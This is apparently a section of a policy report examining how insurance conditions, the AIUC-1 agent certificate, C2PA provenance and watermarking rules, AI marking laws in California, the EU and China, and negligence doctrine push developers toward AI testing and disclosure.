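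OpenAI itself has proposed a formal link between testing and sales. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists a "procurement gate" among the most important requirements in the company's blueprint, alongside severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The institute warns that these requirements have prerequisites the blueprint does not state.

While CAISI's public reporting is on hold, a buyer can learn that a developer takes part in the tests but not how its model performed. By May 2026 five of the largest developers had agreements, so buyers could use participation to tell them from smaller rivals but not from one another. The NSA's "covered" label could help buyers distinguish between these developers' models if they learn of it, though perhaps not in the way officials intended. A bank that wants to find vulnerabilities in its own software may take the label as a recommendation,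 since it marks the models that are best at finding them.

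## Insurance cover that depends on tests and certificates

A bank that buys a government-tested model can still lose money when the model makes a mistake, and it may expect its insurer to pay. Until recently, an insurer would usually have handled such a claim like any other, because ordinary business policies did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" and that insurers are now ending it. According to *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, they have more commonly done so by excluding AI losses than by demanding proof that a client's AI is safe.

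### How an insurer imposes a safety practice

Suppose a company's AI agent issues refunds to customers, and the company's insurer would like the company to pay for an outside red-team test. The agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $2 million claim, so the insurer pays an average of $80,000 a year. If testing the agent and fixing its faults halves that chance, the average falls to $40,000. If the insurer passes on the whole saving as a lower premium, the company has a reason to buy a $30,000 test, but not a $50,000 one.

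The insurer can also ask about testing on the application form and turn down anyone who answers no. Or it can write the test into the policy as a warranty, a promise by the client on which the cover depends. If the client breaks the promise or lied on the form, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim or cancel the policy, depending on local law. A purchasing officer may file a model card without reading it, but an insurer facing a $2 million claim has good reason to check the client's answers.

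An exclusion removes a whole type of loss from the policy. It pushes clients toward testing only if that insurer or a competitor will sell the missing cover to those who have tested.

### Multi-factor login

Cyber insurers used most of these methods to spread multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Security experts had long recommended it. After ransomware claims surged around 2020, insurers began asking about it on their application forms, and within about two years US companies without it had trouble buying a cyber policy.

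In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company protected only its firewall with multi-factor login but had claimed wider use on its insurance application. The company agreed to the cancellation the following month.

Sources disagree on whether insurers made their clients more secure. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, says insurers' requirements improved protection across the whole industry, but gives no measurements. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) collects examples on both sides from many kinds of insurance. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced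 risks to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom the paper cites, use cybersecurity to argue that insurance is a limited way to regulate AI safety.

Claims records alone cannot settle the dispute, since companies with multi-factor login may suffer fewer break-ins partly because they are also more careful about backups and software updates.

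The cyber questionnaire may also be a poor guide to AI risk. For example, a second login code would not stop an AI agent from refunding the wrong customer. Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would benefit if insurers decided they needed new evidence.

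### The Verisk exclusions

Most US insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that has no connection with the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims. The office published a set of optional AI exclusions in July 2025, with effect from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own description of the three versions:

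- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big "I". The word "responses" could be read broadly. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes a run of defective products. Few engineers would call that system generative, but an insurer might argue that each "pass" is a response.

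A claim also only has to arise out of the AI to be excluded. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a researcher at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage warns that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to.

Verisk's description includes no exception for AI that has passed a test. A builder loses the same cover whether or not its software has a full red-team report, so the exclusion by itself gives the builder no reason to test.

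In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins (2026) showed underwriters at Lloyd's of London an absolute exclusion that rules out claims over a company's poor AI training or procedures, and over its own statements about AI. A developer whose policy has this exclusion would have no cover if investors sued it over a misleading model card, so a cautious developer has a reason to publish less.

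### Filings and policies

By April 2026 Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed with state regulators to use the Verisk forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

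Trades Coverage counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to July 31, and 2,369 of them were already in force. A year earlier there had been none. These are records of filings, not of policies, as the headline about "thousands" of policies suggests. An insurer that files one form in all 50 places creates 50 records, so the total could come from about 82 such insurers, or from several hundred that each filed in a few states. Once a form is in force, the insurer may attach it to a policy but does not have to.

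Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that the broker Gallagher has seen the exclusions begin to appear in general liability policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think tank's September report, which found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. That finding is compatible with the filings if insurers secured the right to exclude AI before deciding whether to exercise that right.

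Insurers have a commercial reason to avoid broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every client uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to cover the risk and charge for it.

### What the new policies ask for

Clients who lose cover have had few ordinary places to buy a replacement. When Verisk's forms office dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. But in August 2026, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" AI product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer under state-approved terms) filled the new gap.

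Specialists now sell AI cover, mostly through Lloyd's and other markets outside that system. Armilla, which sells on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million per company in January 2026. Cowbell added AI incidents to a cyber policy for companies with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. In November it launched a separate policy for smaller firms that use AI agents, as reported in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). Another insurer, CFC, added AI cover to its intellectual-property policy, according to *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026).

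Two start-ups run tests before they insure AI agents. Klaimee scans public data about an agent, asks 30 questions about how the client governs it, and tests its behavior. It bases the price on the results. According to its launch notice on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Mount red-teams the system in which the client's agent works, helps reduce its failures, and insures the remaining risk.

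Testudo, another Lloyd's agent, instead promised cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I". Its policy is for companies that use other firms' generative AI. It was designed to pay for bodily injury, property damage, defamation and copyright claims, much of what CG 40 47 excludes. A hospital or retailer that qualifies can therefore replace much of its lost cover without a certificate. Testudo decided not to insure AI developers at first, reasoning that they had other policies for professional errors.

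The application questions that Hopkins proposed at Lloyd's are also undemanding. They cover who checks the AI's output, what training staff receive, whether clients consented to the use of their data, how contracts divide liability, and how the company protects the system from cyberattack. They do not include a request for a certificate or a red-team report.

### AIUC-1

One certificate does come with insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that emerged in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, set out to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to a particular agent.

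An accredited auditor reviews the company's policies and technical controls once a year, and testers attack the agent at least every three months. The testers look for harmful or biased answers, deception, and outputs outside the agent's intended job, according to the consultancy CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. They also test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

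ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says that AIUC-1 certification "enabled" its insurance. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The coding company Lovable obtained the certificate in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that customers of a certified agent have cover through Lloyd's against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent. Lovable (2026) announced the certificate without mentioning insurance.

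The test is a condition of cover under these policies, but the standard's own author sells or arranges them. The certificate would be much harder to refuse if independent insurers also demanded it, and neither Testudo's product nor Hopkins's questions suggest that they do.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Vendors choose their own auditor and decide which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because they would have to pay for losses caused by lax certification. How strong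 that reason is depends on how much of each loss AIUC passes to underwriters at Lloyd's.

### Claims that testing is now required

Many of the strongest statements about what companies must do come from firms that sell the solution. Evolve Security sells continuous testing, and its *AIUC-1* calls such testing "a requirement" for any organization serious about the new standards. Armilla advertises AI cover that matches "the terms your customers now require". Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the Verisk exclusions immediately, which would have led those insurers' clients to seek a product like Testudo's.

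These sellers may still be right, since they talk to customers every day. Better evidence would be an insurer requesting a red-team report on its application form, making the report a warranty in a policy, or refusing a claim because the customer had no report. Cyber insurers did all three with multi-factor login. For AI, the clearest examples so far are the start-ups that sell testing and insurance together.

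Stan describes Lovable's certificate as an attempt to satisfy corporate purchasing departments. If enough of these departments required suppliers to carry AI insurance, and most insurers sold it only after a test, the test would become a de facto requirement even if no customer asked for it. But suppliers can skip the test as long as an insurer like Testudo will cover them without one.

### Insurers as private regulators

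Leaving AI safety to insurers is appealing because they lose money when they judge it badly. They can also update their conditions at each renewal, while a legislature may take years to change a law. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on nuclear power to argue that insurers could regulate catastrophic AI risk, possibly better than public institutions can today. Trout expects them to model how accidents happen, monitor their clients, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

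All of this requires insurers to know roughly how large the risk is, and they have few past losses to learn from. The actuary Li adds that an AI agent may leave little record of its actions and behave differently each time. Where loss records are missing, AIUC uses red-team results, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. These results are not enough on their own to estimate losses, because testing doesn't measure how many attacks will come or what each success will cost. If 3% of attacks succeed in testing, an agent that faces 100 attacks a year will suffer about three successful ones, and an agent that faces 10,000 will suffer about 300.

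Competition makes the lack of data worse. Suppose one insurer requires the $30,000 test for the refund agent and charges $50,000 for cover, so the company pays $80,000 in total. A rival that requires no test should charge about $90,000, because it expects to pay $80,000 in claims and has costs of its own. If it charges $70,000 to win customers, the company will choose the rival and skip the test. The rival will lose money on average, but it may not notice for some time, because with 20 such clients it would see no claims in more than four years out of ten.

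Trout recognizes that insurers often underinvest in safety because competitors can copy their advice and benefit from their research. Trout claims that these obstacles disappear for rare, catastrophic losses, and proposes regulated premiums or a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients, to prevent monopoly pricing. But the policies on sale cover far less than a catastrophic loss. Under a $25 million limit, the insurer pays the same amount whether an accident costs $25 million or $25 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for precautions that would only reduce the loss from $25 billion to $25 million.

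Insurers also depend on their clients' losses being largely independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer will pay between about $4 million and $16 million in most years. If all the clients use the same model and only claim when a fault affects them all at once, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million a year either way, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. In its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself agreed that dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behavior are risks.

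CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance for nuclear accidents with a shared industry fund and a cap on liability. It also calls for better loss data and government-licensed organizations to verify AI systems. A backstop could keep insurers in the market, but it would also relieve them of the losses that Trout expects to make them careful. Unless the government set its own safety conditions, a client could get federally backed cover from the insurer with the least demanding checks.

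## Watermarks and provenance labels on platforms

Insurers have so far asked for little proof that an AI system is safe. Platforms ask a narrower question, whether a picture, song or video came from a machine, but they control access to an audience that creators cannot easily replace. Since 2023 several large platforms have made disclosure a condition of posting realistic AI content, and lawmakers have followed. A company that promised the White House in 2023 to mark its generated images must now do so by law if it offers its generator in California, the European Union or China.

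### How software makes and checks a Content Credential

An image generator that supports the C2PA standard hashes and signs a picture it makes, together with a record of how the picture was made. If the user started from a photograph, the record lists the photograph as an "ingredient", along with any credential it already had. A certificate from an outside authority confirms that the signing key belongs to an approved product. The generator can add a signed time stamp so the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires. It then attaches all of this to the file, which usually adds only a few kilobytes. A viewer's software later checks the hashes and the signature.

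C2PA considers forging a credential infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptography, though someone with a stolen signing key could forge one without doing so. Removing a credential takes no skill, since a screenshot copies the picture without its metadata. A website may also discard metadata when it compresses an upload.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture. The generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. Some generators add the pattern to a finished picture, while others build it in as the model produces the image. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes the second method as more secure and resilient.

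A watermark can survive copying that destroys a credential, but not reliably. *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a labeling bill, warns that screenshot tools, file compression and programs such as Photoshop can remove a watermark fairly easily. Detectors also flag unmarked pictures by mistake. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a platform that receives 10 million genuine photographs a day would mislabel 10,000 of them.

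A watermark can also be added to real footage. The committee describes how someone could feed a genuine video into a generator and get it back unchanged except for the watermark. An official filmed taking a bribe could then circulate the marked copy as proof that the video was fake.

Anyone can read a Content Credential with free software, but detecting a watermark usually requires its developer's detector. A viewer who doesn't know which generator made a picture may have to try several detectors. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing a watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies working with Google, whose watermark is SynthID.

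### What platforms ask of creators

In March 2024 YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic videos that they had generated or substantially altered with AI. Creators did not have to label obvious animation or a script drafted by a chatbot. YouTube could add a label itself, and it warned that creators who repeatedly failed to disclose could lose videos or their place in the program that shares advertising revenue. Creators who live on that revenue therefore have more to lose by refusing than hobbyists who earn nothing from YouTube.

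TikTok already required labels on realistic AI content, and in May 2024 it began reading Content Credentials and labeling some uploads automatically. Meta asked users to disclose realistic AI video and audio, and labeled images when it detected industry-standard marks. Photographers complained that "Made with AI" appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Less scrupulous photographers could avoid the label by deleting the metadata that triggered it. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024.

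App stores have asked for less. Google Play requires apps that generate content to let users report offensive output, but that rule does not require the output to be watermarked or labeled.

How well these rules work depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a creator earns $2,000 a month, and an AI label would cut that by 10%, or $200. If omitting the label carries a 1% monthly chance of a six-month suspension, the expected loss is $120 a month, so the creator does better to omit it. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is $240 a month, and the creator does better to disclose.

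The music service Deezer uses its own detection to label fully AI-generated tracks and keep them out of its recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1–3% of streams, but this low share does not measure the label's effect, because many of these tracks never had real listeners. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent.

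Deezer's rule also gives musicians a reason not to declare AI tracks. In the earlier example of five vendors with safety scores, the best vendor disclosed first because disclosure raised its price. An AI label usually lowers the value of a song or a news photograph, so few people will volunteer one, and a platform has to detect AI content or compel disclosure. AI labels therefore probably need a rule to spread, whereas credentials showing that a picture came from a camera could spread through competition because they benefit the photographer.

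### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone can write software that produces Content Credentials. But to conform to the standard, programs that check them must use C2PA's trust list to decide whether a signature is valid, according to *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. A picture signed by an unlisted tool may have matching hashes and still not count as validly signed.

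C2PA introduced its official list of certificate authorities with version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024. According to C2PA (2025), the organization maintained the list internally until the conformance program took over, and any certificate authority that follows C2PA's published policy can now join. Once C2PA has vetted a toolmaker's product, the toolmaker gets a certificate from a listed authority rather than joining the list.

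According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a developer applying to the program must sign a legal agreement, describe how the product creates and stores its keys, explain its protections against abuse, and answer questions from the program's staff. Each accepted product receives one of two assurance levels, which its certificates display. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that applicants in the initial phase asserted their own conformity, because audits were complex and the organizers wanted to launch quickly. Certificates issued on that basis depend partly on the developer's own claims, as model cards do.

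Leo Grove, who runs the certificate authority SSL.com, worries that enterprise prices would shut out small teams. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, he offers conforming products a free one-year certificate at the lower assurance level, with up to 10,000 time stamps. An app that stamped 500 exported pictures a day would use those up in 20 days. SSL.com sells a larger package, so it gains if small developers start with the free one. Developers who accept the offer still have to prepare the security evidence.

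C2PA said that products from before the program could keep using certificates on its old interim list until those certificates expired, after which the products could no longer sign. A camera whose maker never updates its certificate could therefore lose a feature that its owner paid for. Pictures signed before the expiry remain valid under the older trust model, although checking programs don't have to recognize that model.

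### Marking laws in California, the EU and China

Legislators have postponed several of these duties, and the current dates are as follows.

| Date | Place | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | China | Generators must label content, and platforms must check uploads |
| August 2, 2026 | California | Large generators must embed hidden marks; extended to generators of any size on September 30 |
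| August 2, 2026 | EU | Newly launched generators must mark their output |
| December 2, 2026 | EU | Generators launched before August 2 must do so too |
| January 1, 2027 | California | Large platforms must read and keep marks; sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer ones that leave no marks |
| February 2, 2027 | EU | Companies that signed the EU code must make their detectors work together |
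| January 1, 2028 | California | New camera models must offer marks and embed them by default |

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, was due to take effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to August 2026 and added duties for platforms, hosting sites and camera makers. From January 2027, large platforms, defined as those that had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding year, must tell users whether provenance data is available and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly strip that data where keeping it is technically feasible.

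A second amendment, SB 1000, took effect on September 30, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment removed an exemption for generators with up to a million monthly users. The 2025 bill set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, so 30 days without marks could cost $150,000. That sum could close a two-person start-up but would hardly affect a large company.

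SB 1000 also requires hidden marks to comply or interoperate with widely recognized industry standards. The bill's author pointed out that platforms only had to read marks that followed such standards, so a generator's own mark could satisfy the law without ever reaching a viewer. The change closes that gap, but generators can no longer comply by using a mark of their own design that works with nothing else.

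In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had a four-month extension, which ended on December 2 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Providers that break the rule risk fines of up to 3% of turnover (PPC Land, *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*, 2026). Meta has signed the code that accompanies the rule.

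The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) shows providers how to meet this duty. Signatories must generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark because, according to the code, no single technique is good enough in most cases. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text does not need one. Signatories must test whether their marks survive cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning. They must also offer the public a free detector, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run.

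The code is a voluntary way to meet a legal duty. In *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission promises signatories more legal certainty, less paperwork, and enforcement that focuses on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in another way. Schepel found the same arrangement in EU product standards, though the code offers a weaker incentive because following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organizations had signed the section for providers by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or the image generator Midjourney.

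IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, judges that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code does not name it. If that is right, C2PA's conformance program has become a de facto requirement for many providers, as DVGW's certificate did for copper fittings. The code still allows providers to use another technique if they can prove to regulators that it works at least as well.

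The two jurisdictions also influenced each other. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), three academics who led the drafting of the EU's marking rules say California's law played an "instrumental role" in their work. A developer that sells in both places can therefore build one marking system, as software vendors did with accessibility.

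China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) give platforms a larger role as gatekeepers. Providers of AI generators must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, plus a visible one where the content could mislead the public. Platforms must check uploads and label them as generated if the metadata shows this, as possibly generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if the platform itself finds traces of AI. Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it generates content with AI and check its labeling documents.

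### How many marks exist and how many survive

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%). Only four (8%) labeled deepfakes adequately. The paper came out in March 2025, before any of the laws in the table applied, so its figures are a baseline for judging those laws, not a measure of current practice.

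Wang and colleagues had found a much higher average on provenance, 84%, among the eight White House signatories that made images or audio. The two studies used different criteria, but the gap also suggests that surveying only famous companies overstates how well the market does on provenance. Many smaller generators run on someone else's model and may never have built a marking system.

Marks also have to survive the upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, and only YouTube gave users any indication that it wasn't real. One video isn't enough to establish a rate. But if 38% of AI pictures carried marks and one platform in eight passed them on, viewers would see labels on about 5% of AI pictures. California's ban on stripping marks, due on January 1, addresses the loss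 on platforms, which no generator can fix alone.

### What people may infer from a missing mark

Someone who sees an unmarked picture might assume it is real, because AI pictures are supposed to carry marks, or distrust it, because an honest photographer could have signed it. The sounder inference depends on who uses the marks. Suppose 1,000 pictures are in circulation, 300 made by AI and 700 taken with cameras, and nobody strips or fakes a mark.

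| AI pictures with marks | Camera pictures with marks | Chance that an unmarked picture is from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 38% | 0% | 21% |
| 95% | 0% | 2% |
| 38% | 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 90% | 18% |

If only AI companies adopt marks, an unmarked picture becomes more likely to be genuine. If most cameras sign their pictures while many generators don't, an unmarked picture is probably fake, but an editor who rejected all 256 unmarked pictures in that case would throw out 70 genuine photographs. If platforms stripped every mark, the share of unmarked pictures that are fake would return to 30%, and a missing mark would no longer help identify fakes.

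The 2% in the third row understates the risk. People who want to deceive will choose a generator that leaves no mark, so the 15 unmarked AI pictures are likely to include the most harmful ones. SB 1000's author worried that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true, so the law dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are still the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from.

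Many people in experiments by Jin and colleagues were not suspicious enough of silence, which suggests that ordinary viewers will tend to trust unmarked pictures. Professionals may be more suspicious. Once most phones can produce signed photographs, an insurance adjuster who handles hundreds of pictures of damaged cars has reason to ask for them. A news agency could do the same, and neither would need a law to do so. If they refused unsigned photographs, that would be good evidence that the camera mark had become a de facto requirement for the people who supply them.

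The burden would fall on people with older equipment. California's camera rule covers only devices first produced for sale from 2028, so many honest photographers will be unable to sign their images for years. Others will have good reasons not to sign, such as someone who films police violence and may not want to attach a time and a device to the video. C2PA's core standard does not identify people, but WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video, told the EU code's drafters that companies would disagree about which signed metadata counts as personal data. Under the final code, signatories are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

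Open-source tools raise two difficulties. A photographer may edit a signed picture in a free program that has no recognized certificate, and the edited file will fail the check even though the photograph is genuine. The user of an open image generator can also delete the code that adds the mark. The law firm William Fry notes that open-source systems remain fully subject to Article 50, but the EU code asks their developers only to warn users against removing metadata, not to forbid removal in the license.

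California puts more of the pressure on model download sites, which from January may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't mark its output. An open-source developer may therefore need to include a working watermark for its model to be listed. The developer could still post the model on its own website, but fewer people would find it there.

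## Courts and statutes that refer to voluntary frameworks

The marking laws in California, the EU and China made a voluntary practice compulsory. Judges and legislators can also leave a framework voluntary but give it some weight in deciding liability. A jury may hear that a developer never followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or a statute may protect developers that did. The pressure on a firm to follow a framework depends on how much weight the law gives it, which lawyers dispute.

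### Negligence and the tugboats without radios

Someone injured by an AI product would usually sue under tort law, the law of compensation for harm. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. The court sets the standard of care by considering what a reasonably careful person or firm would have done in the same position, so a defendant may not know exactly what the standard was until the trial is over.

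An industry's usual practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it does not settle the question. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, trace this principle to *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 ruling by a US appeals court. Tugboats without working radio receivers had missed reports of an approaching storm. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, so the owners could argue that they had followed industry custom. Judge Learned Hand held them negligent anyway. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

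In a later tugboat case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second sensor would cost a delivery-robot company $300,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of $20 million in injuries from 5% to 2%. The sensor would prevent an average of $600,000 in harm a year, twice its cost. A court could find the company negligent for leaving it out, even if no competitor used one and the company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

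### Whether the NIST framework is already the legal baseline

Fryc makes the common claim that courts are already using frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, and that following one is becoming a baseline for reasonable conduct even in states with no AI law. The claim appears in *Incentives or Obligations?*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

Fryc bases this claim on a 2000 decision about a South Carolina school district and a 2012 decision about a cruise line, both of which predate the framework NIST released in 2023. In both cases, the court treated industry standards or advisory guidelines as evidence of the care a defendant owed. The decisions support the prediction that a judge would let a jury hear about the NIST framework, but Fryc names no decision in which a judge used it to define the standard of care. Elsewhere in the article, Fryc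 says more cautiously that courts "can" use such frameworks.

Hurwitz and Lu looked at how courts have treated technical standards. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and reviewed the results by hand, which left 107 reported cases involving products such as ladders, forklifts, cars and medical devices. They conclude that defendants almost never win a case just because they followed a standard, and rarely lose one just because they ignored it. The result depends on what a party is using the standard to prove.

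| Case | What a party used the standard to argue | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022) | The company was careless | Treated industry and company standards as evidence only |
| *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022) | The product was defective and its maker careless | Let the jury consider ISO standards as one factor |
| *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) | The design was safe because it met the standards | Excluded the evidence |
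| *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008) | A safer design had been feasible | Allowed a standard published after the product was made |
| *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) | The industry knew of a danger in 1974 | Held that a 1975 standard could not prove this by itself |
| *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005) | A manufacturer had broken workplace-safety rules | Excluded the rules because they applied to employers |

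In *Saunders*, the company had also violated a federal permit, and the court gave that violation much more weight than the private standards. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking certain legal rules counts as a failure of care in itself. Violating a voluntary framework does not have this effect unless a legislature or regulator has adopted the framework.

Pennsylvania's highest court excluded the evidence in *Sullivan* because the claim was for strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The court reasoned that evidence of compliance with a standard shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. An AI developer sued under this rule could not show the jury its certificate. Most other states are more permissive, according to Fryc, so whether a certificate helps a developer could depend on the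 state.

Similar disputes are likely over AI. If a model released in 2024 injures someone, its developer can object that a 2026 standard did not exist at the time, and the plaintiff can reply that the standard shows what was feasible. A hospital and its software supplier may disagree about which of them a framework was written for. If the framework is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organizations manage AI and not the products themselves, the two sides would have to argue mostly about records and audit trails rather than the model's answer that caused the harm.

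Hurwitz and Lu expect AI frameworks to matter first through expert witnesses. Few jurors can judge a developer's training methods for themselves, so an expert who compares those methods with a recognized framework will probably persuade them more than one who offers only an opinion. Judges have excluded experts who mentioned a standard without applying it to the facts.

The survey has serious limits, most of which Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge. It covers only reported decisions, is not a complete or random sample, and mixes states with different laws. They therefore list recurring questions and don't count how often each side won. They also gave their summaries and outlines to ChatGPT. It looked for further patterns and drafted the half of the article that contains the survey, and a human then revised the draft. At least one error remains, in a footnote that merges a 2009 Pennsylvania case and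 a 2005 New York case into a single Michigan decision. The survey's main conclusion doesn't depend on that footnote and agrees with *The T.J. Hooper*, but the error is a reason to check any particular case before relying on it.

Reported decisions also leave out most settlements. A company with no record of its safety work may settle early because its lawyers don't want to explain the missing record to a jury, and no judge would write an opinion in the case. The survey could therefore underestimate how much frameworks affect what companies pay.

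Fryc and the survey disagree more about law than about money. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million claim and has a 50% chance of losing. If evidence that it followed the NIST framework cuts that chance to 40%, the evidence saves the developer $1 million on average. If compliance were a complete defense, it would save $5 million on average. Following the framework might be worthwhile in either case, but only a complete defense would let the developer stop worrying about whether it had been careful enough.

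Citing a standard may do little to help a defendant. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash, is one of the few cases involving an automated system to reach a verdict so far. The judge let Tesla refer to an engineering society's scale of driving automation, which Tesla wanted to use to show that its system needed a driver's full attention. In August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

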